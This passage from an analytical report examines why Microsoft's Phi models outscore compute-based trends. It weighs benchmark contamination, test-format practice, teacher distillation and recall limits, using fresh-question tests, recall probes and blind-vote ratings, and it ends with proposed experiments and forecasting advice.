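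The case is strongest for MMLU, because the evidence there doesn't depend on fine-tuning. Newer models lost nearly all their lead when the researchers removed the lettered options. There is no equally simple check for GSM8K. A model has to work out a number and write it down, so practice at the task is also practice at arithmetic and reasoning. The newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K could be largely a real improvement in mathematics that older models were able to learn quickly from the right examples.

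## Leaked test questions and results on fresh ones

Some of a small model's lead could also come from test questions that leaked into its training text. This is the most damaging explanation for Phi's high scores, because a lead from leaked questions would disappear on new ones. It is also one of the easier explanations to test, and researchers have tested it on several Phi models.

### How questions get into synthetic data

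Many benchmark questions are on the web. Abdin and colleagues point out that versions of some tests are on Hugging Face's site, and that the makers of tests like MMLU often took their questions from web pages. Synthetic data can also leak questions, because the teacher model may have learned them. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI found a quarter of HumanEval in GPT-4's training data. A developer who asks a model like that for thousands of short Python exercises may get some reworded HumanEval questions.

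Developers usually look for leaks by searching for identical runs of words. For Phi-4, Abdin and colleagues flagged any training passage that shared 13 consecutive words with a test question, apart from stock phrases such as common sets of answer options. They also flagged passages that shared enough seven-word runs with a question. Using this method, they found that a problem about oarsmen in Orca-Math, a largely synthetic collection, was nearly identical to one in the AGIEval test. They acknowledge that the method can miss rephrased questions because it relies on matching wording.

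Yang and colleagues showed how much training on rephrased test questions can raise a model's score. They had a language model rewrite the questions until a word-matching filter no longer flagged them, then trained other models on the rewritten versions. Llama 2 13B rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. A 13-billion-parameter coding version of Llama rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval. Translating the MMLU questions into Chinese raised the score almost as much, to 80.9%.

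These gains are close to a worst case. The models trained on little except the test, and for MMLU they trained on it 16 times. In an ordinary pretraining run, a leaked question is a tiny fraction of the text, and the model may not memorize it.

Yang and colleagues looked for leaks in real training data by finding the training examples closest in meaning to each test question and having GPT-4 judge whether any was a rephrased copy. CodeAlpaca, a collection of 20,000 coding tasks written by an OpenAI model, contained rephrased versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems (12.8%). They also found 26 of the problems in CodeExercise-Python, a different and much smaller collection than phi-1's similarly named exercises.

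Public code also contains test questions. A sample of 500,000 files from The Stack, the main source of phi-1's filtered code, contained versions of 31 HumanEval problems. CodeAlpaca, which is 25 times smaller than that sample, contained two-thirds as many.

Some of these matches may be coincidences. One CodeAlpaca example asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, an exercise that appears in HumanEval but also in many programming courses. A teacher model could easily write it without having seen the test.

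The size of the leak limits how much it can raise a score. If a model can solve a share p of the problems by itself, and it also recalls the answers to a leaked share f, its score will be

y = p + f × (1 − p)

Phi-1's base model scored 29% on HumanEval. If 12.8% of the test problems had leaked into the exercises, that would raise the score to at most 38%, assuming the leaked problems are no easier or harder than the rest. For leaks alone to produce phi-1's final score of 50.6%, about 30% of the problems would have to have leaked.

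### Phi-1 without the exercises most like HumanEval

Gunasekar and colleagues tested for a leak of that size. Word matching found four HumanEval problems that shared 13 words in a row with any of phi-1's exercises, and all four were false alarms. They then used a more sensitive method with two measures of similarity. One compared lists of numbers that another model computed to represent what each piece of code does. The other compared the code's structure, ignoring names and comments.

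Even at the strictest setting of this method, 71 of the 164 problems had a close match among the 880,000 exercises. Gunasekar and colleagues removed the about 42,500 matching exercises and fine-tuned the base model again on the rest.

| Model | All 164 problems | 71 problems with a close match | 93 other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1, all exercises | 50.6% | 81.7% | 26.9% |
| phi-1, closest matches removed | 50.6% | 74.6% | 32.3% |
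| StarCoder, with an added prompt | 41.5% | 57.7% | 29.0% |

With the strictest definition of a match, the overall score didn't change. With looser definitions, it fell to between 45.1% and 46.3%. The loosest removed 354,000 exercises, 40% of the total, including many that only vaguely resembled HumanEval. With that definition the score was 45.1%, so about three-quarters of the gain from the exercises remained.

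This is good evidence that copied exercises did not produce most of phi-1's gain. StarCoder, an open coding model with 15.5 billion parameters, didn't train on phi-1's exercises, yet it also did much better on the 71 problems than on the other 93, so the 71 are easier. But phi-1's lead over StarCoder comes almost entirely from those 71. On the other 93, the original phi-1 was slightly behind StarCoder, and the retrained version was ahead by only three problems. Phi-1 seems to be especially good at the kinds of problem its exercises covered, as one would expect from practice.

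The test also can't rule out that some HumanEval problems leaked into phi-1's base model, because Gunasekar and colleagues removed only exercises and left the filtered public code and synthetic textbooks unchanged. Leaks in public code would give phi-1 little advantage over its competitors, though, because many of them train on the same code.

In a separate check, a team with no access to the exercises or the finished model wrote 50 new problems in HumanEval's format, trying to make them unlike anything in ordinary code or programming courses. GPT-4 graded the solutions, with partial credit. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. Gunasekar and colleagues describe phi-1's score as significantly higher, but the difference is one point. On HumanEval, phi-1 scored 51% and StarCoder scored 34%, or 41.5% with an added prompt.

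Partial credit makes it hard to compare phi-1's leads on the two tests directly, but the ranking also changed. A 350-million-parameter version of phi-1 beat StarCoder by 11 points on HumanEval but trailed it by 6 on the new problems. Part of phi-1's advantage therefore seems limited to familiar kinds of problems.

Phi-1's results on the new problems are still impressive. The exercises raised its score from 37% to 52%, so what it learned from them carried over. It also tied with StarCoder, which took about 220 times as much compute to train, although StarCoder had to learn many programming languages and phi-1 only Python.

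### New problems in the style of GSM8K

The largest independent test of this kind comes from Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems designed to match GSM8K. A model that had memorised GSM8K should do worse on GSM1k.

The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. People wrote all the new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to produce a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the reviews. The researchers then removed another 170 so that the answers would be about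 as large as those in GSM8K.

They also checked directly whether the new problems matched the old ones. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five and succeeded 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen others solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. The new problems therefore seem to be no harder, and perhaps slightly easier. A third check used models that predate GSM8K and so can't have seen it, but it is less informative because GPT-2, the one with published scores, got less than 1% right on both sets.

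The table shows some of the results, with the drop also converted to log-odds.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop (points) | Drop (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% | 5.1 | 0.24 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 0.25 |
| Phi-3 mini | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 | 0.22 |
| Phi-3 medium | 87.4% | 85.4% | 2.0 | 0.17 |
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2% | 44.8% | 5.4 | 0.22 |
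| Gemma 7B | 51.9% | 47.6% | 4.3 | 0.17 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.1% | 11.6% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | 0.03 |

Zhang, Da and colleagues found that the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size. Gemma and Yi showed the same pattern to a lesser extent, while the scores of the leading models of the time barely changed.

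The pattern across the Phi family is more convincing than any single model's drop, because individual drops are imprecise. Phi-2's could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 10 points. The versions of the table's Phi-3 models that accept longer inputs lost 1.1 points (mini) and 4.4 points (medium), almost the reverse of the figures above. When the researchers used a different prompt, with worked examples that didn't come from GSM8K, Phi-2's drop shrank to 3.4 points and Llama 3 8B's to 1.3.

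Even the models whose scores dropped most could still do the mathematics. Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, not far behind Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

### Comparing Phi-2's drop with its lead

Phi-2's drop of 0.25 in log-odds is small next to a typical Phi residual. Mertens and colleagues estimate a developer effect of 1.41 for Microsoft, nearly six times as large. On their slope, the drop corresponds to about a 2-fold difference in training compute, and the developer effect to a 60.5-fold difference. Even a 10-point drop, at the upper end of the plausible range, would be only 0.41 in log-odds. The comparison is rough because their estimate is for MMLU-Pro and the drop is for grade-school mathematics.

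Comparing Phi-2 with Llama 2 7B avoids that problem, since both models have scores on both tests. Phi-2's lead in log-odds is 2.07 on GSM8K and 2.05 on GSM1k. Phi-2 scored lower on the new problems, but Llama 2 7B's score fell almost as much relative to where it started. The margin of error on the change in the lead is about 0.3 either way, so leaked questions could account for some of the lead, but probably no more than about a sixth.

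A trend line leads to the same conclusion. If a line through the two Llama 2 models in the table is extended down to Phi-2's training compute, Phi-2's residual is 3.2 on GSM8K and 3.3 on GSM1k. A trend based on two models is crude, but if leaked questions had a large effect, the residual should have been much smaller on GSM1k's new problems.

Phi-2 scored 1.4 points higher than Llama 2 70B on GSM8K but 4 points lower on the fresh questions in GSM1k. New questions like these can therefore change which of two closely matched models looks better, but Phi-2 keeps most of its lead over the score predicted from its training compute.

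### Are leaks behind the drops?

A drop in score on new problems doesn't prove that a model trained on the old ones. To look for more direct evidence, Zhang, Da and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. A model usually assigns a higher probability to a passage it has trained on. Models that assigned the test a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was fairly weak (rank correlation 0.36, p = 0.03).

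Math-Shepherd and the Llemma models are exceptions. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model fine-tuned for mathematics, gave the test a fairly low probability but had one of the largest drops. The researchers suspect that the reward used in its training passed on information about GSM8K solutions without the problems themselves. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, even though they gave the test a high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8K examples in the training data.

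Zhang, Da and colleagues conclude that leaks are probably only part of the cause. A developer could get the same result by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark, or by training several versions of a model and releasing the one with the best GSM8K score.

But GSM1k can't measure the full effect of such practice. Its writers imitated GSM8K so closely that people could hardly tell the two apart. A model that has practised on hundreds of thousands of similar word problems will do well on both sets, so this part of its advantage won't show up as a drop in score. Phi-2's undiminished lead over Llama 2 7B is therefore evidence against leaked questions, but it is little help in judging how much Phi-2 gained from training on the test task.

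The boundary between the two isn't always clear. Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K test question about a man's age that matched one in the training set except for the names and numbers. A model that learns the solution as a template could answer the test question without having seen it. Testing on GSM1k would reveal this only if the template didn't fit the new problems.

### Phi-4 on the November 2024 mathematics contests

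GSM1k came out too early to include Phi-4, so Abdin and colleagues ran their own test on fresh questions. They used the AMC 10 and AMC 12, multiple-choice contests that are the first step in selecting the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The November 2024 questions became public on 6 November at the earliest, and Microsoft had collected all of Phi-4's training data by then. The researchers also fixed the training settings before running the test.

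The four contests had 25 questions each, with 78 different questions among them. A correct answer earned 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing, for a maximum of 150 per contest. Each model answered every question several times, and the researchers averaged the results. All the models often failed to follow the instructions for marking their final answer, so the researchers used GPT-4o to extract it from each solution.

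Microsoft tested three candidates for the final Phi-4, and all three scored above 89, which is equivalent to about 15 correct answers out of 25. Random guessing would earn about 30. Phi-4 beat models of similar size and some much larger ones. The reasoning model QwQ scored 124.5, but it has more than twice as many parameters and generated four times as many tokens.

The AMC result shows that Phi-4 can solve competition problems whose answers it hasn't memorised. Because MATH consists of similar problems, leaks are also unlikely to explain most of the model's 80.4% score on it. But the result doesn't show how much leaks added to that score. Abdin and colleagues didn't report results on a matched set of older contests, so the AMC test doesn't allow the comparison between old and new problems that GSM1k does.

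The test has only 78 questions, and a different set of equally hard ones could easily move a model's score by 10 points or more, so small differences between models mean little. The AMC also changes little in style from year to year, and Phi-4 trained on tens of millions of questions and solutions from websites and other sources, probably including many old contest problems.

The AMC test covers only mathematics, while the estimate of Phi-4's 14-fold lead over Meta's trend line comes from MMLU-Pro. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* also includes results on two broader benchmarks. PhiBench is a private set of questions written by Microsoft's team, and LiveBench is a public benchmark whose organisers regularly add new questions to limit leaks. The table compares Phi-4 with Llama 3.3 70B.

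| Benchmark | Phi-4 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 70.4 | 64.4 |
| PhiBench | 56.2 | 57.1 |
| LiveBench | 47.6 | 57.6 |

Phi-4 leads on the older public test, roughly ties on Microsoft's private PhiBench, and trails by 10 points on LiveBench. The PhiBench result may overstate Phi-4's ability, since Microsoft used that test to choose the model's data mixture.

Llama 3.3 70B scored 10 points higher than Phi-4 on LiveBench, but it probably used about 7.5 times as much training compute. If LiveBench scores rise with compute as MMLU-Pro scores do, 3.2 times as much compute would be enough to produce that gap. Phi-4 would still be about 2.3 times as efficient as Llama, compared with about 17 times on MMLU-Pro in Microsoft's tests.

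Leaked questions may explain why Phi-4's advantage is smaller on LiveBench, but its weakness at following instructions is a more obvious explanation. LiveBench includes tasks that test this skill. On IFEval, which also tests it, Phi-4 scored 63.0 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 89.3. The LiveBench result is therefore better evidence that Phi-4's advantage varies across skills than that Phi-4 memorised MMLU-Pro.

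### Did scores on AIME 2025 shift after its release?

Instead of writing new questions, researchers can look for a jump in scores after a test becomes public. Zhang, Jin and colleagues did this in *Prescriptive Scaling* with the 2025 AIME, a harder contest for students who do well in the AMC. If scores on two mathematics tests both follow S-curves in compute, their log-odds should rise together along a straight line. The researchers therefore predicted each model's AIME score from its score on MATH-500, a test that had been public for longer:

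logit(AIME 2025) = α + β × logit(MATH-500) + γ × N + error

N is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025, when the AIME questions could first have leaked, and 0 for earlier ones. If later models had trained on the questions, their AIME scores should be higher than their MATH-500 scores predict, which would make γ positive.

With 90 models, mostly from leading laboratories, the estimate of γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). If there were no real shift, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 15% of the time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues conclude there is no clear evidence of inflated scores but don't rule out a modest effect.

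That caution is right, because a non-significant result can be compatible with a substantial effect. For an ordinary two-sided test, a p-value of 0.15 puts the estimate about 1.44 standard errors above zero, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a small negative shift to a positive one about 2.4 times as large as the estimate. The data are therefore consistent with no contamination, but also with more than twice as much as the researchers measured.

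The test could also be wrong in either direction. More of the later models reason at length, which may help more on AIME than on the easier MATH-500 and make γ positive without a leak. If later models had also been trained on more of MATH-500, their predicted AIME scores would be too high, which could hide a real leak.

The evidence for small models is more limited. Zhang, Jin and colleagues evaluated many recent ones, including versions of Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 1B, but they used the six benchmarks from the second Open LLM Leaderboard. Those questions were public well before either model came out, so a high score could reflect ability, training on similar questions or leaked answers.

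## Tests that tell the explanations apart

All five explanations can account for the same high exam score, but they predict different effects on a small model's lead when the test or the method of counting compute changes. Each table entry gives the result expected if that explanation were the only cause. Bold marks a result that only one explanation predicts. A test can't distinguish between explanations whose entries in its row match.

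| Test | Long training | Better data | Teacher | Test practice | Leaks | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of obscure facts | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks | Vanishes | Vanishes | Phi-4 has no clear lead |
| Same questions, unfamiliar format | Stays | Stays | Stays | **Vanishes** | **Shrinks** | Newer models lost their MMLU lead; Phi untested |
| Equal fine-tuning | Stays | Shrinks | Shrinks | **Vanishes** | Stays | Newer models lost their lead on MMLU and GSM8K; Phi untested |
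| Fresh questions of the same kind | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | **Vanishes** | Phi-2 kept most or all of its lead |
| Counting teacher compute | Stays | Stays | **Vanishes** | Stays | Stays | Minitron 4B lost its lead; Phi-4's depends on how much of GPT-4o's compute to count |
| Ordinary use | Stays | Stays | Stays | Vanishes | Vanishes | Phi-4's lead shrinks |

For long training, "lead" means a lead over models of the same size, since long training predicts no lead at equal compute. Comparing models at equal compute is therefore the best way to distinguish long training from better data, because the two explanations have the same entries in five of the six rows.

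The better-data and teacher-model explanations also have matching entries in five rows of the table. Counting the teacher's compute distinguishes them only if people wrote the better text, because if a teacher model wrote it, both explanations describe the same training run.

### Phi-4's uneven scores

Phi-4 does far better on some tests than on others. The table shows the scores, in per cent, of models that Abdin and colleagues tested with the same prompts.

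| Benchmark | Phi-4 | Phi-3 (14B) | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.8 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 86.3 |
| MATH | 80.4 | 44.6 | 75.6 | 66.3 |
| SimpleQA | 3.0 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 20.9 |
| IFEval | 63.0 | 57.9 | 78.7 | 89.3 |
| DROP | 75.5 | 68.3 | 85.5 | 90.2 |

Phi-4 beats Qwen 2.5 14B by about 5 points on MMLU and MATH but trails it by 16 on IFEval and 10 on DROP. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or using no commas. DROP's questions are about a passage in the prompt, and many require counting or arithmetic. A small memory for facts can't explain Phi-4's deficits on these two tests, because neither depends on obscure knowledge.

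Microsoft's choice of post-training data for Phi-4 may explain some of this pattern. Abdin and colleagues list about 250,000 examples for the first round of preference training, in which a model learns to favour better answers over worse ones. Multiple-choice questions make up 53% of them and mathematics another 31%. A second round used about 850,000 pairs of answers to more varied prompts. The first round is direct evidence that Phi-4 was trained on the format of tests like MMLU, but it doesn't show how much that training helped.

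SimpleQA is harder to interpret. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues built it from short factual questions that each have one indisputable answer and were difficult for GPT-4 (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). A grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and an ideal model would decline to answer when it wasn't confident. Many models guess instead, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark for false statements by language models.

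A model that declines to answer some questions can appear to have less knowledge than it does. Suppose two models can each answer 8% of a set of questions correctly. One answers every question and gets 8% right. The other declines when its confidence is low, including on half the questions it could answer correctly, so it gets 4% right but makes far fewer false statements. Counting only correct answers would make the second model appear to have half as much knowledge as the first.

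Learning to decline questions could easily have affected Phi-4's SimpleQA score. Both rounds of its preference training included examples meant to discourage invented answers, about 47,000 in total including safety data. Before post-training, Phi-4 scored only 0.7 points below Phi-3 on TriviaQA and 8.9 points above it on MATH. These scores are more informative than SimpleQA because neither model had yet learned to decline. They suggest that Microsoft greatly improved the model's mathematics between the two versions while its recall hardly changed.

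More training on reasoning doesn't seem to have fixed the weakness with facts. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) still lists plausible but inaccurate or outdated information among the later model's limitations.

### Why facts take more room than skills

Research on how much language models can store may explain this pattern. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that in experiments with controlled collections of facts, such as the capital of a country, models could store about 2 bits per parameter. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

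*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. The two estimates put Phi-4's storage limit between 28 and 50 billion bits and Llama 2 70B's at five times as much. Neither model can use all of this capacity for facts, because both also need parameters for grammar and reasoning.

A skill can be compact because a model can reuse the same steps, such as those of long division, on any number of problems. But knowing when one museum opened doesn't help a model work out when another did. If a museum could have opened in any of 500 years, storing the right year takes about 9 bits, and a better explanation of the subject wouldn't reduce that. Li therefore expects better training methods to fit more reasoning into a small model but not many more facts.

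To test this, Li wrote and collected 1,400 questions, later cut to 1,311, whose answers a model can't work out from other knowledge. They range from the capital of Norway to the river that an obscure Russian stream joins. Li fitted a line to the results of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

share correct = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The line fits well (R² = 0.91), so it can also be used in reverse, to estimate how large a typical model with a given score would be. Phi-4 answered 43.2% of the questions correctly. Since (0.432 − 0.242) / 0.159 is about 1.2, its score is typical of a model with 16 billion parameters.

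| Model | Parameters | Correct answers | Size implied by recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 4 billion | 28.9% | 2 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 39.2% | 9 billion |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 43.8% | 17 billion |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 40.0% | 10 billion |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 43.2% | 16 billion |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 billion | 56.8% | 113 billion |

Phi-4's recall is about what its size predicts. It also has no clear lead over Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which took nearly the same amount of compute to train. All three scores are within 4 points, and differences that small mean little here, since the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models differ by almost 5 points. Li's size estimates are often wrong by a factor of two, and sometimes by a factor of more than three.

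The questions also show how a model can do well on MMLU but badly on SimpleQA. Li sorted them into seven levels of obscurity. Phi-4 got at least 96% right on the two easiest levels and at most 10% on the three hardest. MMLU draws largely on knowledge that textbooks repeat, while SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard even for GPT-4.

Li gives no credit for declining to answer, so refusals also lower these scores. The estimated size of Anthropic's Claude Opus drops from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. Phi-4 could likewise recall somewhat more than its score reflects.

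Recall at a given size has barely improved over time. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models gained about 0.13 percentage points a month on Li's questions, and the true trend could be zero. Published scores rose by 0.8 points a month on MMLU-Pro and 2.0 on GPQA. Newer models generally have more training tokens, better text and more distillation from teacher models, so none of these seems to have improved recall much, though more frequent refusals could be hiding a modest gain.

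Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, found a similar difference in controlled experiments. They trained models of different sizes with the same compute, at budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. For each budget, they looked for the model sizes that gave the lowest loss on answers to knowledge questions and on code. The best models for knowledge were larger, and trained on less text, than the best models for code.

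The difference could have come from the training mixture, which was 58% knowledge-rich documents and 20% code, so the researchers varied those shares at the smallest compute budget. Adding more of either raised the best model size for that skill, but knowledge still needed more parameters than code when each had the same share. The result may not carry over exactly to Phi-4, because the researchers used code as a stand-in for reasoning and their largest compute budget was less than 1/250 of Phi-4's.

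Phi-4's uneven scores may come partly from training a small model for a long time. Llama 3 8B's scores are also uneven, since it beats Llama 2 70B at coding but scores lower on MMLU. Uneven scores are therefore weak evidence that Microsoft's textbook data in particular explains Phi-4's results. The comparison with Phi-3, which has the same number of parameters, is stronger evidence.

### What people prefer in ordinary use

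Blind votes test models in a way that is less like an exam. On LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), visitors enter their own prompts, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one that the higher-rated model wins. It publishes separate ratings for hard prompts and, on another leaderboard from the same day, for longer conversations.

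The two Llama 3 models give a rough estimate of how these ratings rise with compute. If both were trained on 15 trillion tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model used 8.75 times as much compute as the 8-billion-parameter one. It rates 61 points higher on hard prompts and 68 points higher in longer conversations. A tenfold increase in compute would therefore add about 65 points on hard prompts and 72 in longer conversations. The two Llama 2 models give fairly similar estimates of 63 and 58 points.

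The compute factors below are relative to the line through the two Llama 3 models. The ratings are from October 2025, and the figures after ± are the site's margins of error.

| Model | Compute (FLOPs) | Hard prompts | Longer conversations | Compute factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1155 ± 8 | 1135 ± 10 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1214 ± 6 | 1204 ± 8 | 1 and 1 |
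| Phi-4 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1272 ± 8 | 1239 ± 10 | 6.7 and 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.3 × 10²³ | 1251 ± 6 | 1249 ± 7 | 6.2 and 7.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1329 ± 18 | 1344 ± 26 | 50 and 72 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63 × 10²³ | 1275 ± 5 | 1272 ± 7 | 1 and 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 × 10²³ | 1317 ± 5 | 1316 ± 6 | 4.4 and 4.1 |

Phi-4 also stays above the Llama 3 trend in ratings based on votes, so its advantage isn't confined to exams. Its rating on hard prompts implies that it would win about two out of three votes against Llama 2 70B, which had the same training compute. Practice and leaked questions alone could not easily produce that result.

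However, Phi-4's lead over Llama 3.3 70B mostly disappears in the voters' ratings. Meta released that model in the same month as Phi-4, which makes it a good comparison. Phi-4's higher MMLU-Pro score implied that it was about 17 times as efficient, but the voters' ratings imply a factor of 1.5 on hard prompts and 0.6 in longer conversations.

Gemma does even better against Phi-4. Mertens and colleagues put Microsoft almost 10-fold ahead of Google on MMLU-Pro, but on hard prompts, Gemma 2 9B has nearly the same compute factor as Phi-4, and Gemma 3 12B's is about seven times as large as Phi-4's. The figure for Gemma 3 12B is uncertain because the model had fewer than 1,000 votes on hard prompts, but the margins of error are too small to put Phi-4 ahead. None of these factors include teacher models' compute.

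The older Phi-3 medium, which also has 14 billion parameters, does worse. It scored 77.9% on MMLU in Microsoft's tests, compared with 66.5% for the base version of Llama 3 8B in a different test setup. Yet voters rated the two models about equally on hard prompts (1208 and 1214) and rated Phi-3 medium 65 points lower in longer conversations.

The order was much the same a year later. In November 2026, the site, now called Arena, ranked 427 models for everyday chat (Arena, 2026). Gemma 3 12B was 244th, Gemma 3 4B 295th, Gemma 2 9B 324th, Phi-4 331st and Llama 3 8B 347th. Gemma 3 4B ranked above Phi-4 with less than a third of its parameters. The newer Gemma 4 31B was 84th, ahead of OpenAI's much more compute-intensive GPT-4.5 at 96th. Relatively small models can therefore do very well in ordinary use, though Gemma 4's training compute is unknown.

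These results fit the idea that practice on exam formats inflated Phi-4's MMLU-Pro lead, but they don't prove it, because votes also depend on tone, length and how well a model follows instructions. Llama 3.3 70B rates 42 points above Llama 3 70B, a model of the same size, on hard prompts, and better post-training could account for much of that gap.

Developers can also train models to win votes on LM Arena. Willison (2025), in *12 posts tagged “lm-arena”*, quotes a statement from the site that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised for human preference. The site added the public version and changed its policies. Developers can therefore target a high rating just as they can target a high exam score, although training for exams will probably raise a model's rating less than its exam scores.

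Phi-4 does better in Microsoft's own tests on long documents. The table shows results from HELMET, a set of practical tasks, with inputs of up to 16,000 tokens. The tasks use different scoring methods.

| Task | Phi-4 | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an entry in a long file | 99.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 |
| Answering from retrieved Wikipedia pages | 57.1 | 59.1 | 62.2 |
| Learning to classify from many examples | 77.0 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
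| Ranking search results | 54.4 | 50.3 | 63.3 |
| Answering questions about a long document | 36.0 | 29.7 | 36.7 |
| Summarising legal documents | 40.5 | 42.3 | 41.9 |

On a simple average, Phi-4 scores about 61, level with Llama 3.3 70B and slightly ahead of Qwen 2.5 14B. Llama probably used 7.5 times as much training compute, so Phi-4 keeps a substantial efficiency advantage on this kind of work. It does worse on the Wikipedia questions even though the prompt supplies the pages, which fits its low score on DROP. Phi-4's lead carries over to some practical tasks but not others, and a single efficiency figure would hide that difference.

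### The remaining cruxes

Several disagreements remain because researchers haven't run the right tests on Phi models. Most of these tests would take little compute compared with training a new model.

| Open question | Experiment | Decisive result |
|---|---|---|
| Does Phi-4's lead depend on lettered options? | Give Phi-4, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3 8B the same MMLU-Pro questions with and without options | If the lead disappears without options, Phi-4 is better at the format and doesn't know more |
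| Would the lead survive equal practice? | Fine-tune all three models on the same ten-option questions, with answers written by people | Practice can't explain any lead that remains |
| Did MMLU-Pro questions leak? | Write a matched set of new questions, as Scale AI did for GSM8K | A much larger drop for Phi-4 than for the others would point to leaks |
| Why does Phi-4 do worse in conversation? | Give each company's base model the same post-training and repeat the blind votes | If Phi-4 catches up with Gemma, post-training was the problem |

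These tests can't separate better text from a stronger teacher, because Microsoft combined the two. That requires new models, trained at equal compute, with the source of the text, the teacher and the test-like content varied separately. Six training mixtures would be enough:

| Source of the text | Test-like content removed | Test-like content added |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | A | B |
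| The same pages, rewritten by a weak model | C | D |
| The same pages, rewritten by a strong model | E | F |

Comparing C with A would measure the benefit of rewriting, and comparing E with C would measure what a stronger teacher adds. Comparing B with A, D with C and F with E would show the effect of practice and whether that effect depends on the rest of the training text. For a fair test of practice, B, D and F would have to use the same questions and answers, written by people so that they don't come from a teacher model.

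The models trained on each mixture would need the same number of parameters and training tokens, so that long training couldn't cause the differences between them. The researchers would also remove benchmark questions and close paraphrases from all six mixtures. They could then add a known number of benchmark questions to extra copies of mixture A and train models on them to measure how much leaks raise scores.

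Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10²³ FLOPs. Training each of the six versions at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs would take about 6.7 × 10²³ FLOPs, or roughly four-fifths of Phi-4's training compute. Generating 200 billion tokens of synthetic text with a strong 200-billion-parameter model would add 8 × 10²² FLOPs. The researchers could repeat the synthetic text in longer runs, as Microsoft did, provided they repeated the web pages equally often.

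The design needs more than one model size at the smaller compute budgets. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues found that the best size for a given skill varied by almost 50% across training mixtures, so a test at one size could favour one mixture by accident. Repeated runs at the smallest budget would also show how much scores vary by chance.

The researchers could then fit the results with

logit(y) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + s + t + p

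where s is the effect of rewriting, t the extra effect of a strong teacher and p the effect of test-like content. Each effect converts to a compute factor in the same way as a residual. If the effects change between 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOPs, the formula would need separate values for each budget, and extending them to Phi-4's scale would be risky.

Even here, exam scores alone would not be enough to tell the explanations apart. The experiment should also test each model on Li's recall questions, new questions and a test without answer options, then use the same post-training and blind votes for all of them. Suppose F scores 0.9 log-odds higher than A on MMLU-Pro, which is about the size of Phi-4's lead over Meta's trend line. If most of that gap came from p and disappeared without answer options, practice would be the main explanation. If most of it came from t and carried over to the blind votes,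 the main explanation would be the teacher.

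## How to forecast a new small model's scores

Forecasters don't yet know exactly why some small models score higher than their training compute predicts, but they can still forecast a new model's scores reasonably well. A developer's next model usually gets much the same data, teacher model and test practice as its last one, so it should beat the common trend by a similar margin, whatever the cause.

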